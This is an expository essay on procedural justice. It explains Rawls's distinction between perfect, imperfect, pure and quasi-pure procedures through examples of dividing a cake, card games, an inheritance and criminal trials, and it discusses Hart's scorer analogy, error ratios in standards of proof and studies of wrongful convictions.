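# Fair decision procedures when no independent standard says which outcome is correct

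## Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Philosophers, lawyers and social psychologists all study it, though they often mean different things by the term. Three familiar examples show that procedures can relate to their results in different ways. Four friends share a cake, and the one who cuts it takes the last slice. A court tries a man for burglary. Card players bet against one another all evening, and each keeps whatever he has after the last hand.

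Each case has a procedure, a set of steps that fixes who acts, in what order and on what information. Each also has an outcome, the state of affairs at the end of those steps, such as who holds which slice, the verdict or the cash in each player's pocket. The cases differ in whether they have an independent standard, a test of the correct outcome that one can state without mentioning the procedure used to reach it. "Each friend gets a quarter of the cake" is such a test, and so is "the court convicts the man if and only if he committed the burglary". The card game has no such test. "Each player ends with what the betting left him" does not qualify because it mentions the betting.

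A standard can exist even where nobody can apply it directly, so there can be a right answer that people have no reliable way of finding. A man accused of breaking into a house either did it or did not, and the trial does not change that fact, but he may be the only person in the courtroom who knows it.

### The three kinds

In section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1971) classified procedural justice by whether there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and whether there is a procedure sure to meet it. Perfect procedural justice has both. His example is dividing a cake among several people, where the standard is equal shares and the procedure is to have the person who cuts take the last piece.

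If each of the others takes the largest slice left, the cutter gets the smallest. The smallest of *n* slices is at most 1/*n* of the cake, and equals 1/*n* only when all the slices are the same size. In a group of four, a cutter who makes slices of 30, 30, 25 and 15 per cent gets 15 per cent, whereas cutting evenly would get him 25. So a cutter who wants as much cake as possible cuts evenly. This depends on assumptions that Rawls mentions and then sets aside as details, including that the cutter can cut equal pieces and wants the largest piece he can get. It also depends on the others wanting large slices. If the cutter knows that the other three are dieting, he can cut one very large slice and expect them to leave it for him. Even with the details set aside, Rawls thought perfect procedural justice rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

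Imperfect procedural justice is the case in which an independent standard exists but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial. The law wants a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence, and those who design trials choose the rules of evidence and the order of proceedings with that aim, so far as the law's other purposes allow. They can expect the right result most of the time, but a court that follows the law carefully may still convict an innocent person. Rawls reserves the phrase "miscarriage of justice" for such cases, where the injustice comes from an unlucky combination of circumstances and nobody is at fault. The phrase does not cover a conviction that the police obtained by planting evidence, because somebody broke the rules.

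In pure procedural justice there is no independent standard, and the outcome is fair because people actually carried out a fair procedure. The card players are an example, provided that their bets are fair. For Rawls a fair bet has an expected gain of zero, as when a player stakes 10 for a one-in-four chance of winning 30 (¼ × 30 − ¾ × 10 = 0). The players must also bet voluntarily, nobody may cheat, and they must come to the table under fair conditions. Background conditions like these must hold before a procedure can make its outcome fair. When they do, the players may end up with any division of the money they brought, and every division is equally fair. Rawls is slightly more guarded, calling the final distribution fair, "or at least not unfair". The entry *Justice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. A coin toss is a fair way to decide which team starts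 a match, and neither team has a claim of justice to start.

Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income and positions in a whole society as a matter of pure procedural justice. Once the institutions were just, nobody would need to track how particular people's fortunes changed and judge whether each change was just in itself. He added that the result must fall within a certain range. This condition brings his proposal close to quasi-pure procedural justice, in which a standard rules out some outcomes and a fair procedure chooses among the rest.

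He compares his view with utilitarianism, the doctrine that institutions should produce the greatest net balance of satisfaction. A utilitarian has an independent standard for judging distributions of income, since one will yield more satisfaction than another however it came about. For the utilitarian, then, economic institutions are a case of imperfect procedural justice, like a trial. He and the utilitarian would classify the same institutions differently even if they agreed on every detail of how those institutions work. Calling a case "pure" is therefore a moral claim that no fact about the outcome taken by itself decides whether the outcome is just, and examining how the institutions work can't establish that claim.

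### Why the cake is not a pure case

Rawls's cake example is a case of perfect procedural justice. He explicitly assumes that the fair division is an equal one, and the cutting rule is justified because it produces that division. The example can be mistaken for pure procedural justice because the rule looks fair on its face and people who have followed it seldom argue afterwards. But if the slices come out at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the friend with the smallest piece can complain simply because they are unequal. To complain about losing at cards, a player has to show that someone cheated, that the odds were crooked, or that he never freely agreed to play.

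The case changes if we drop the assumption that equal shares are fair. Suppose one of the friends has not eaten since yesterday, and the group thinks shares should depend on need. There is still an independent standard, but the cutting rule now makes it harder to meet, because it gives the cutter a reason to cut equal slices regardless of who is hungry. Or suppose the friends think no particular division is the right one. Then an uneven division might be fair simply because they followed the rule, which would make this a case of pure procedural justice.

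In *Procedural Justice*, a law-review article on fairness in civil lawsuits, Solum (2004) considers three reasons why the cutting rule might be fair. The first is that it guarantees equal slices, which he doubts because a compass and some plane geometry would be more reliable. The second is that it strikes a good balance between accuracy and effort, since it gets close to equality with little trouble. The third is that the cutter's part in the cutting might validate whatever slice the cutter ends up with, even a small one. Only the third reason doesn't depend on the size of the slices. People who agree that the rule is fair may therefore have quite different reasons, and the difference will become apparent when the slices are uneven.

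### The requirement of actual performance

Rawls also holds that pure procedural justice requires people to have actually carried out the procedure. It is not enough that they could have reached the same outcome by following it.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each start with 100 and make a series of fair bets, after which Anna has 220, Ben 50 and Carl 30. Now suppose instead that they never bet, and Anna stole 50 from Ben and 70 from Carl. The resulting division is the same. If a division were just whenever fair bets could have produced it, Anna could defend the theft by pointing out that fair bets could have had the same result. Since fair bets can lead to any division of the 300, every division would pass this test, even one in which Anna had stolen everything. Rawls rejects the test because it "would permit far too much".

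In perfect and imperfect procedural justice, an outcome can be right even if no one followed the procedure. If the friends have a baker divide the cake equally with a compass, the division is fair although no one followed the cutting rule. A judge who convicts a burglar on a coin toss behaves outrageously, but the verdict is correct because the defendant did commit the burglary. In pure procedural justice, no such independent fact exists, so an outcome can't be called right unless the procedure was carried out.

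Under pure procedural justice, therefore, nobody can tell whether an outcome is fair without knowing how it came about. If Anna, Ben and Carl disagree about what happened that evening, counting the money again will not help them. It also matters when they consent. If the three had agreed beforehand to let a computer simulate an evening of fair bets and to pay out accordingly, they would have carried out a procedure, in effect a lottery. If Anna instead runs the simulation the next morning until it prints the figures she wants, the three have not carried out a procedure.

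History is also central to Robert Nozick's political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a distribution is just if everyone acquired their holdings legitimately, for example by contract or gift, from someone who was also entitled to them, and so on back to a just first acquisition. The overall shape of the distribution is irrelevant. Rawls requires more than legitimate transfers. He holds that a just procedure for distributing income is possible only under a just constitution and just economic institutions, which officials must administer impartially.

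### Fair, legitimate, and felt to be fair

People who call a decision fair may be judging its procedure, its outcome or both. A fair procedure can have an unfair outcome, as when a properly conducted trial sends an innocent person to prison, and an unfair procedure can reach the right result by chance. The fairness of a procedure does not always depend only on how often it produces the right result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers judge procedures largely by the outcomes they tend to produce, but one can also ask whether a procedure gives people an adequate chance to put their claims, or forces them to reveal humiliating information. Two procedures with identical results may differ in these respects.

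A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it as binding, which they can have even when the decision is wrong. Solum points out that final judgments in civil cases bind the parties even when those judgments contain errors. He explains that without a court, even neighbours who both want to obey the law will disagree about what it requires of them, because they know the law and the facts imperfectly, general rules leave gaps, and everyone is partial to their own side. A final judgment sets out how they must act from then on. He argues that it has the authority to do so only if the parties had a meaningful chance to take part, which means at least notice of the case and an opportunity to be heard.

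Suppose a court hears a boundary dispute between two neighbours, misreads an old survey and puts the line a metre out. The outcome is wrong, but on Solum's account the loser has reason to move the fence once no appeal remains. If the other neighbour had moved the fence himself and happened to put it on the true line, the outcome would have been right, but nobody would have had reason to treat his act as a ruling. A fair procedure is not enough to give a decision authority either. If two strangers toss a fair coin for a third person's bicycle, the owner can ignore the result.

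Psychologists have mostly studied whether people feel that a procedure was fair. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021), in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, summarise this research and name four factors behind the feeling: whether the authorities treated people with respect, seemed trustworthy, seemed neutral, and gave people a chance to put their side. Feeling fairly treated can matter to people as much as winning or getting what they deserved. People who feel fairly treated are also more inclined to regard the authorities as legitimate and to obey the law. Meyerson and colleagues explain that social psychologists count an authority as legitimate if the people subject to it think it has the right to rule, whereas philosophers ask whether it has that right.

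People can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair. In a survey, they might rate a judge highly for listening patiently to both sides, even if he had settled the case with a friend the night before, and rate an honest draw poorly because it took place behind a closed door. Meyerson and colleagues note that many social scientists value procedural justice as a means of securing compliance, but an authority that deserves no obedience could in principle use the same means. Schaap and Saarikkomäki (2022), in *Rethinking police procedural justice*, argue that research into policing relies on a distinction between process and outcome that is blurred, both in the measures researchers use and in how they understand police work. When an officer stops and searches someone in the street, for example, it is hard to say whether the search is part of the process or the outcome. Such surveys are good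 evidence of what people resent and what they will tolerate, but showing that a procedure is fair requires a further argument about why people are owed respect, neutrality or a hearing. Meyerson and colleagues likewise call for moral theory to complement the empirical work.

### Whether perfect and imperfect really differ

According to an objection published in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences* in 2004, perfect and imperfect procedural justice differ only in how one describes the procedure.

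Whether a procedure counts as perfect or imperfect procedural justice can depend on how it is described. Suppose a man sharing a cake among four people aims for 25 per cent each, but his hand is unsteady and he cuts slices of 28, 26, 24 and 22 per cent. He takes the last and smallest, and the friend who chose third also gets less than an equal share, through no mistake of her own. If the procedure was "cut four equal slices and take the last", he did not carry it out, and anyone who does is certain to end with equal shares, so the procedure is perfect. If it was "try to cut four equal slices and take the last", he followed it exactly and the shares were still unequal, so the procedure is imperfect.

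The same move works for trials. If we define a trial as a process in which witnesses give only true and complete testimony and jurors draw only correct conclusions, it too is certain to reach the right verdict, and every wrongful conviction counts as a failure to hold the trial properly. Rawls rules this out by saying that a court can go wrong even when it has conducted the proceedings properly. But he assumes that the person cutting the cake can cut equal slices, and he makes no similar assumption about the abilities of witnesses and jurors. To that extent, the objection succeeds.

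The word "feasible" in his definition supports a partial reply. A feasible procedure must consist of steps that people can follow, and can know they are following, without already knowing the right answer. "Convict him if and only if he did it" fails this test because it restates the standard without telling a jury how to meet it. A man with a tremor who judges by eye can't reliably follow "Cut four equal slices", but someone with kitchen scales can, by weighing and trimming each slice. The unsteady cutter is therefore a case of imperfect procedural justice that scales would remedy. Courts have no comparable instrument for deciding who committed a disputed burglary.

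On this reading, the distinction between perfect and imperfect procedural justice survives, but as a matter of degree. It depends on what people can do and check, so better tools can move a case from imperfect towards perfect. Calling a procedure perfect has no definite meaning without stated assumptions about the people who carry it out. Pure procedural justice can't be treated in the same way. However precisely card players specify the rules of betting, they won't produce a test, independent of the bets, for who should have the money.

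## Four ways an independent standard can be missing

People often say that nobody can tell which decision is right, so a fair procedure is the most anyone can ask for. They may be describing any of four situations, not all of which are cases of pure procedural justice.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are settling their grandmother's estate and have four things to decide.

- She left one clock. Both want it, neither has a better claim, and both would rather lose it to the other than sell it and split the money. No independent standard exists for which of them should have it.
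- In her will she asked them to give the village library between £1,000 and £3,000. Here there is a standard, but it permits many different sums.
- She also left them £10,000 to share "fairly". Ruth, who is out of work, thinks the money should go by need. Daniel, who nursed their grandmother for two years, thinks it should go by what each of them did for her. They reasonably disagree about which standard is right.
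- She told a nurse which of them was to have her ring, but the nurse died before passing the message on. There is a standard, since the ring should go to whichever of them she named, but nobody can check the outcome against it.

### The clock and the ring

Ruth and Daniel might toss a coin for the clock and then another for the ring. The toss for the clock is a case of pure procedural justice. Once they accept that their claims are equal, no further fact makes it right for Ruth rather than Daniel to have it, so whoever wins a fair toss has it fairly. The toss for the ring would look exactly the same, but it is a case of imperfect procedural justice. If their grandmother had named Ruth and Daniel wins, he gets a ring that should have been Ruth's, although neither of them did anything wrong.

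Unlike the clock, the ring has an independent standard, even though Ruth and Daniel have nothing to go on in either case. As with a disputed burglary, a standard can exist without anyone being able to apply it directly. Procedural justice is imperfect when no procedure is sure to reach the right outcome, and the ring is an extreme case of this. Rawls treats utilitarianism in the same way. He points out that its standard requires comparing and adding up different people's satisfactions, and that people's estimates of these may reflect bias and self-interest, but he still counts it as an independent standard, "in principle anyway".

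A right answer affects what Ruth and Daniel should do before they decide, even if nobody will ever know it. Suppose a friend of the nurse half remembers the conversation, and memories like hers are right seven times in ten. Going by her memory gives them a 70 per cent chance of getting the ring to the right person, compared with 50 per cent for the coin. If they thought of the ring as they think of the clock, they would have no reason to ask her. People can often compare how accurate procedures are even when they can't check a particular result, for example by testing each one on cases where they already know the answer. No such comparison is possible for the clock, because there is no right answer for a procedure to find.

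If Ruth and Daniel have looked everywhere and the evidence is evenly balanced, tossing a coin for the ring may still be sensible. But the result is provisional, because the winner may have to hand the ring over if a letter from the nurse turns up a year later.

### The allowed range

Even the decision about the clock is partly governed by an independent standard. The clock should go to Ruth or Daniel, so they couldn't fairly include a passing stranger in the toss. Whether a decision has an independent standard therefore depends partly on which outcomes are under consideration. If everyone in the village is considered, the standard rules out everyone except Ruth and Daniel, but no standard determines which of the two should get it.

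The library gift is a clearer example of this structure. The will rules out £500 and £5,000 but gives no reason to prefer £1,200 to £2,800. If Ruth suggests £1,400 and Daniel £2,600, and they agree to meet halfway, £2,000 is the right sum only because they settled it that way. This is quasi-pure procedural justice, with an allowed range of £1,000 to £3,000.

Rawls introduces the idea in section 31 of his book, where he asks how to apply principles of justice to actual laws. He imagines four stages. People first choose the principles, then a constitution, then particular laws, and finally judges and officials apply those laws to individual cases. Decisions at each stage must stay within the limits set earlier. Just laws are those that rational legislators would pass if they kept within a just constitution and tried conscientiously to follow the principles. When several different laws meet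 that test, a law is just if it is one of them and the legislature has actually enacted it in a way that a just constitution authorises.

Neither condition is enough by itself. A law that forbids a minority to practise its religion lies outside the range, no matter how large a majority voted for it. A moderate tax that a minister imposes by decree may lie well inside the range, but the legislature never enacted it. As with Anna's theft, the decree is not justified just because a proper procedure might have had the same result.

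In section 54, Rawls gives the example of how much a society should save for later generations. His principle of just savings excludes extremes but does not specify a figure. Suppose, for illustration, that it excludes saving less than 5 per cent of national income or more than 25 per cent, and that parliament votes for 12. A citizen who preferred 15 can't show that 12 is unjust. Rawls calls the majority's decision in such cases "practically authoritative, though not definitive". He denies that they are cases of pure procedural justice, because the vote does not literally define the right result. The dissenters just cannot establish their point from the conception of justice they share with everyone else. This is a little hard to reconcile with section 31, where he says that institutions within the range are "equally just", since that would leave the dissenters with no point about justice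 to establish.

Rawls holds that a theory of justice is not defective merely because it can't choose between 12 and 15 per cent, and that we should expect such indeterminacy. He would judge a theory by whether the range of options it permits fits our considered judgments better than the ranges of rival theories do, and by whether it identifies the graver wrongs more sharply. He thinks violations of equal basic liberties are often plain to see, whereas with economic policy people can often say only that a law is not clearly unjust. His defence is good as long as the range excludes the grave wrongs, but it would not help a theory that permitted almost everything.

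Oba, in *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality*, attributes the indeterminacy mainly to complex and ambiguous evidence. He holds that any outcome within the range can count as just, even though nobody can be certain that it is the most just. But if one law is the most just and the evidence is too poor to identify it, the legislators are in the same position as Ruth and Daniel with the ring, and their procedure is imperfect. Rawls invites Oba's reading in section 31, where he moves quickly from its being unclear which law ideal legislators would choose to justice itself being indeterminate. He is more careful in section 54, where he says that complicated evidence is not always the reason and that the principles themselves may leave a range of options open. There is an allowed range in the sense used here only when the principles themselves leave the options open.

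In practice, a legislature may be free to choose within the range and still be unsure where the range ends. A quasi-pure procedure can therefore produce a mistaken outcome if legislators misjudge the limits and choose something beyond them.

### Disagreement about which standard is right

How to divide the £10,000 is the hardest of the four decisions to classify. Suppose dividing it by need would give Ruth £7,000, and dividing it by what each of them did would give her £3,000. They agree to let three cousins vote, and the cousins choose need by two to one. We can interpret this vote in two ways.

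On one reading, there is a correct standard of fairness, and either Ruth or Daniel is wrong about it. The cousins may be wrong too, so their vote is a case of imperfect procedural justice. Rawls takes this view of most legislation. He says there is "nothing to the view" that what the majority wills is right, and that even ideal legislators, voting impartially on what justice requires, would only be estimating the answer. He contrasts them with buyers and sellers in a perfectly competitive market, who must concede that the result is efficient if they have any opinion about it. Citizens normally comply with a law that passes, but they need not concede that it is just.

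If a vote is an estimate, we can ask how accurate it is. Rawls mentions a suggestion that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of the three cousins has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right 35 per cent of the time. Rawls warns against taking much comfort from such calculations, because we would first have to know that the voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and because people influence one another in discussion, so their votes are not independent. He still expects discussion to help, since nobody knows everything the others know.

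On the other reading, Ruth and Daniel have only the procedure to rely on because of the dispute itself. Each has a reasonable view and neither can show that the other is mistaken, so appealing to the correct standard only restarts the argument. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting on similar grounds. In passages quoted in *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002), he argues that majority decision gives equal weight to each person's view when a group has to select one, and that this respects persons as well as being a technical device for acting together. His argument doesn't require the majority to be more likely to be right. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, thinks this argument counts against supreme courts that review legislation and against theories that base political authority on a public conception of justice. Rawls relies on such a conception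 to set his allowed range. If citizens disagree about justice as deeply as Waldron thinks, they will disagree about the range as well.

The two readings may suit different disputes. In *Justice and Democracy*, Valentini argues that when people merely disagree about justice, we should value democracy only as a means, if at all, but that when their disagreement is reasonable, justice itself requires democracy. If Daniel had claimed the larger share because he thought men should inherit more than women, Ruth would have had no reason to treat his view as one of two the cousins should choose between.

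Even on the second reading, the vote is not quite a case of pure procedural justice. A man who has lost fairly at cards has no reason to think that the money should be his, but Daniel can accept the result of the vote and still think that £7,000 is too much for Ruth. The vote may have made the decision legitimate, but it has not shown that his view of fairness is wrong. This would be pure procedural justice only if nothing made either view correct, and disagreement alone does not establish that. (Moral constructivists, who hold that a suitable procedure of reasoning makes a moral view correct, would put the choice differently.) Reasonable standards also limit the cousins' decision to something like an allowed range, since neither need nor past care would justify giving Ruth nothing. According to *Sadurski on Legitimacy*, we can't hope to design a "pure procedural democracy" on the model of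 Rawls's pure procedural justice, although democratic procedures do express values of their own.

The view that the procedure alone makes the result just faces a further difficulty, because people who disagree about shares can disagree about procedures too. Daniel might object to the cousins and propose the vicar, whom he expects to sympathise with carers. If the parties then need a procedure for choosing between the cousins and the vicar, they can quarrel about that as well. At some point they have to rely on a reason for preferring one procedure, such as the equal respect that Waldron invokes, and that reason can't come from a vote. The second reading therefore explains well why Daniel should go along with the result, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the result is just, whatever it is.

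### The scorer and the scoring rule

Somebody usually has to have the last word, but they can still make a mistake. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart draws this distinction in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He is answering people who say that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody within the legal system can overrule the highest court.

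Hart imagines a game that people play without an official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they usually agree. They then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. A player's own count no longer affects the result, and in one sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer's job is to apply it as well as he can. He may be careless, drunk or dishonest, and may credit a run to a batsman who never moved. His rulings are final but not infallible, so the run will count even though it is a mistake. The players could set up an appeal, but appeals have to end somewhere, and whoever hears the last one can also get it wrong.

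He contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A player in an ordinary game who says "that was a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, only unofficially, whereas in scorer's discretion the player could only be predicting what the scorer will say. There would also be nothing for the scorer to get right or wrong.

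An ordinary game can survive some bad rulings. But if they become frequent, or if the scorer openly stops following the rule, the players will either refuse to accept his rulings or end up playing scorer's discretion. Hart thinks the same is true of courts. A supreme court's decision stands until the legislature changes the law, and its judges could in theory agree to ignore even the clearest statutes. That would transform the legal system, but the mere possibility doesn't show that judges have no standard to follow now.

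For Hart, the scoring rule, like other rules, has a core of settled meaning and an "open texture" at its edges, where the scorer has to make a choice. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepts that judges exercise discretion and even make rules where existing law leaves a question open, but denies that this turns judging into scorer's discretion. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes an earlier paper, written at Harvard in 1956, in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. On this view, a judge who may choose any sentence from two to five years still owes reasons for choosing four. Even within an allowed range of outcomes, there may be limits on how someone chooses among them.

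In Rawls's terms, an ordinary scorer carries out an imperfect procedure. Scorer's discretion resembles pure procedural justice because no independent standard exists, but the game can still be unfair. If a scorer awards every point to his brother's team, he can't be mistaken about the score, but the other team still has good reason to complain.

### Two questions to ask about a decision

Hart's contrast suggests two questions for telling what kind of decision one faces. Could the decision be mistaken even though everyone followed the procedure? Would a later discovery, about something other than how people carried out the procedure, be a reason to reverse the decision? The answers differ across Ruth and Daniel's decisions.

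| Decision | Could it be mistaken? | What discovery would be a reason to reverse it? | Kind of procedural justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the clock | No | None, if their claims really were equal | Pure |
| How much to give the library | Only if the sum is outside the range | A misread figure in the will that puts the sum outside the range | Quasi-pure |
| Who gets the ring | Yes | A letter from the nurse naming the other grandchild | Imperfect |
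| How to share the £10,000, if one standard is correct | Yes | A convincing argument that the cousins chose the wrong standard | Imperfect |
| How to share the £10,000, if only the procedure can settle it | Not in a way that either can establish to the other | None, though they may agree to vote again | Close to pure, within limits |

The second question leaves out discoveries about the procedure because these can be a reason to reverse any of the decisions. If the coin had two heads, Ruth and Daniel should toss again for the clock as well as the ring. The question is also only about whether a discovery would be a reason to reverse the decision, not whether it would be a sufficient one. If film shows that the scorer missed a run in a cricket match ten years ago, the league may still refuse to change the result because teams need settled results. The scorer still made a mistake, even though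 the result is final.

People can regret an outcome without having found a mistake in it. If Daniel wins the clock and leaves it to rust in a damp garage, Ruth may wish the coin had landed the other way, but she has not learned that the clock was hers. If she found a note in which their grandmother had promised it to her, she would learn that their claims had never been equal. There would have been a right answer all along, as there was for the ring, and they would have been wrong to think that no independent standard existed.

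When Ruth and Daniel are unsure whether a right answer exists, they do better to look for one before tossing a coin. They lose an afternoon if they search for evidence about the clock and none exists. But if they toss for the ring without asking the nurse's friend, they may give it to the wrong person, a mistake they could have avoided.

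## Trials, where a standard exists but can be missed

A criminal court, like Ruth and Daniel with the ring, is looking for a right answer that no procedure is sure to find, but it usually has more evidence. Suppose the police charge Peter with breaking into a house. The jurors didn't see the break-in, so they have to rely on evidence such as a neighbour's report of seeing someone of Peter's build and a stolen radio in Peter's car. They may reason sensibly from this and still be wrong, because Peter may have bought the radio from the burglar.

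Many rules of procedure make the right verdict more likely. One lets Peter's lawyer cross-examine the neighbour and ask how dark it was. Other rules make the right verdict less likely, because the law has other purposes. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the example of courts that let the police keep an informer's name secret even when the defence has asked for it. People might stop informing if they expected courts to expose them.

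### Fair trials and right verdicts

A trial can be fair or unfair and its verdict right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Suppose Peter is accused of a break-in. A fair trial reaches the right verdict if an honest court convicts him and he did it. It reaches the wrong verdict if an honest court convicts him because a neighbour mistook him for someone else. An unfair trial reaches the wrong verdict if police officers plant a radio as evidence and send an innocent Peter to prison. It reaches the right verdict if Peter is guilty and a crowd drags him to the village hall, shouts down everything he says and locks him in a cellar for the two years a court would have given him.

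The crowd's verdict is correct, so the fault must lie elsewhere. The same crowd would have convicted an innocent man just as readily, which is a good reason for a state not to rely on crowds but doesn't explain why Peter, who is guilty, has been wronged. Dworkin imagines someone punished without trial for a crime we are absolutely certain he committed. There is then no risk of convicting an innocent person, but Dworkin thinks we still feel that the man has suffered an injustice. He connects this feeling with the idea that society must hear people before officially reaching conclusions that discredit them morally, but he leaves open exactly what the harm is.

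Peter can also object that the crowd had no authority over him. Poama (2012), in *The Globalization of What?*, quotes an example from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who imagines his neighbours setting up a tribunal to try local adulterers and summoning him before it. He may well be an adulterer, and they may give him a fair hearing, but his marriage is none of their business and a fair hearing can't change that. By the same reasoning, the villagers would still wrong Peter even if they let him speak and call witnesses.

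None of this makes Peter innocent. The police should let him out of the cellar, and a proper court could then try him for the burglary. The court would aim to establish the same fact that the crowd happened to get right. Card players who discover cheating can also deal again, but their first game had no correct result for the second to recover.

### How sure a jury should be

Jurors who can't be certain have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and that depends on how bad they think each kind of mistake is. Let the cost of acquitting a guilty person be 1, and the cost of convicting an innocent one be *b*. Here *b* is the error ratio, the number of times worse one mistake is than the other. If the probability that Peter is guilty is *p*, convicting him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *b*, because there is a 1 − *p* chance that he is innocent. Acquitting him has an expected cost of *p*.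 Convicting is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *b* < *p*, that is, when *p* > *b*/(1 + *b*).

With *b* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, which matches the "balance of probabilities" that courts use in most civil cases. With *b* = 10 it is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ten comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that insisted on certainty would convict almost nobody. Because no finite *b* gives a threshold of 1, it would also have to hold that no number of mistaken acquittals could matter as much as one mistaken conviction.

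The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the same derivation and notes that it omits the benefits of correct verdicts. These can be included in *b*, which then compares how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit him with how much worse it is to acquit a guilty person than to convict him. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* criticizes sayings like Blackstone's for skipping this step. A doctor deciding which patients to treat would weigh what the treatment does for the sick against what it does to the healthy, rather than recite how many healthy people may suffer side effects for each sick person who goes untreated. This is a fair objection to picking a ratio because it sounds right, but not to the formula, since the weighing Kaplow recommends is a way of arriving at *b*.

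The ratio might also differ between crimes. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, remarks that the same standard of proof applies to war crimes and to petty theft. A long sentence makes a mistaken conviction worse, which suggests a higher threshold for serious charges. But releasing a murderer is also worse than releasing a shoplifter, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

DeKay (1996) explains in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a conviction threshold of 0.91 may produce any ratio of mistaken acquittals to mistaken convictions, and not necessarily ten to one. The ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent. Suppose the evidence leaves 900 defendants with a 0.95 probability of guilt and another 100 with a probability of 0.05, and that these probabilities are accurate.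 The court convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 5 are guilty. That is nine mistaken convictions for each mistaken acquittal, under a standard meant to favour defendants. How bad each kind of mistake is can't be inferred from how many of each a court makes.

### A choice between two procedures

Legislators face the same question when they choose rules for all trials. Suppose 1,000 people will stand trial, and 900 of them are guilty. Procedure A convicts 2 per cent of the innocent and acquits 20 per cent of the guilty. Procedure B requires stronger evidence, so it convicts 1 per cent of the innocent but acquits 35 per cent of the guilty.

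| Procedure | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | All mistakes | Total cost if *b* = 10 | Total cost if *b* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 180 | 182 | 200 | 580 |
| B | 1 | 315 | 316 | 325 | 515 |

Moving from A to B spares one innocent person but lets 135 more guilty people go, so B is better only if *b* is greater than 135. Anyone who uses Blackstone's ten as the error ratio should choose A, even though it convicts twice as many innocent people.

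Which procedure is better also depends on facts, such as how many of the 1,000 are guilty. If only 500 were guilty, A would convict 10 innocent people and acquit 100 guilty ones, while B would convict 5 and acquit 175. B would then be better for any *b* above 15. A third procedure that convicted 1 per cent of the innocent and acquitted 15 per cent of the guilty would be better than both A and B, whatever the value of *b*.

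The independent standard determines which verdicts count as mistakes, and research can try to estimate how many there are. But even someone who knew who broke into which houses would still have to choose *b*, the number of mistaken acquittals that are as bad as one mistaken conviction.

### Disagreement about the error ratio

People disagree about *b*, and many disagree with the law. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, analysed national surveys of more than 12,000 people and found that most Americans consider the two mistakes equally bad. A sizeable minority thought it worse to acquit the guilty. Taken literally, an error ratio of 1 would let a jury imprison Peter on the same standard of proof that decides whether he owes his landlord rent. These findings mean that legislators can't assume the public shares Blackstone's view. But surveys can't show that the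 majority is right, and people might answer differently if they imagined themselves on trial.

*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues against Blackstone's principle. It traces the principle's prominence partly to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and says that modern defenders consider the costs of mistakes only case by case. It argues that once we consider how the whole system responds, the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and may even harm them. The two procedures above suggest one way this could happen. Under A, 98 of the 278 people acquitted are innocent (35 per cent), compared with 99 of 414 under B (24 per cent). An innocent man is slightly more likely to be acquitted under B, but his neighbours have less reason to take the acquittal as evidence that he is innocent.

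The philosopher Larry Laudan (2015), in *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, tries to estimate how often people guilty of violent crimes escape conviction, either at trial or before it. He admits that his figures are imprecise because nobody collected the data for this purpose. According to a critic in *Reducing Error* (2018), Laudan extrapolates from meagre data to conclude that false acquittals are a much bigger problem than false convictions, and recommends imprisoning many more violent offenders for longer. Even with better data on how many violent offenders go free, people would still have to decide how many such failures to accept to keep one more innocent person out of prison.

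### How often courts are wrong

Courts can't keep a list of their wrongful convictions, because a court that knew a defendant was innocent would not convict him. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) partly avoids this problem by studying death sentences, which lawyers and judges review repeatedly for years. About 95 per cent of felony convictions in the United States rest on guilty pleas, which hardly anyone re-examines. An innocent prisoner is therefore more likely to be identified on death row than anywhere else.

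Gross and colleagues studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. Of these, 117 (1.6 per cent) were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That figure underestimates how many were innocent, because some prisoners had only recently arrived on death row and more than a third had left it for ordinary prison, usually with a life sentence. The search for mistakes largely stops once a prisoner no longer faces execution. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still facing it.

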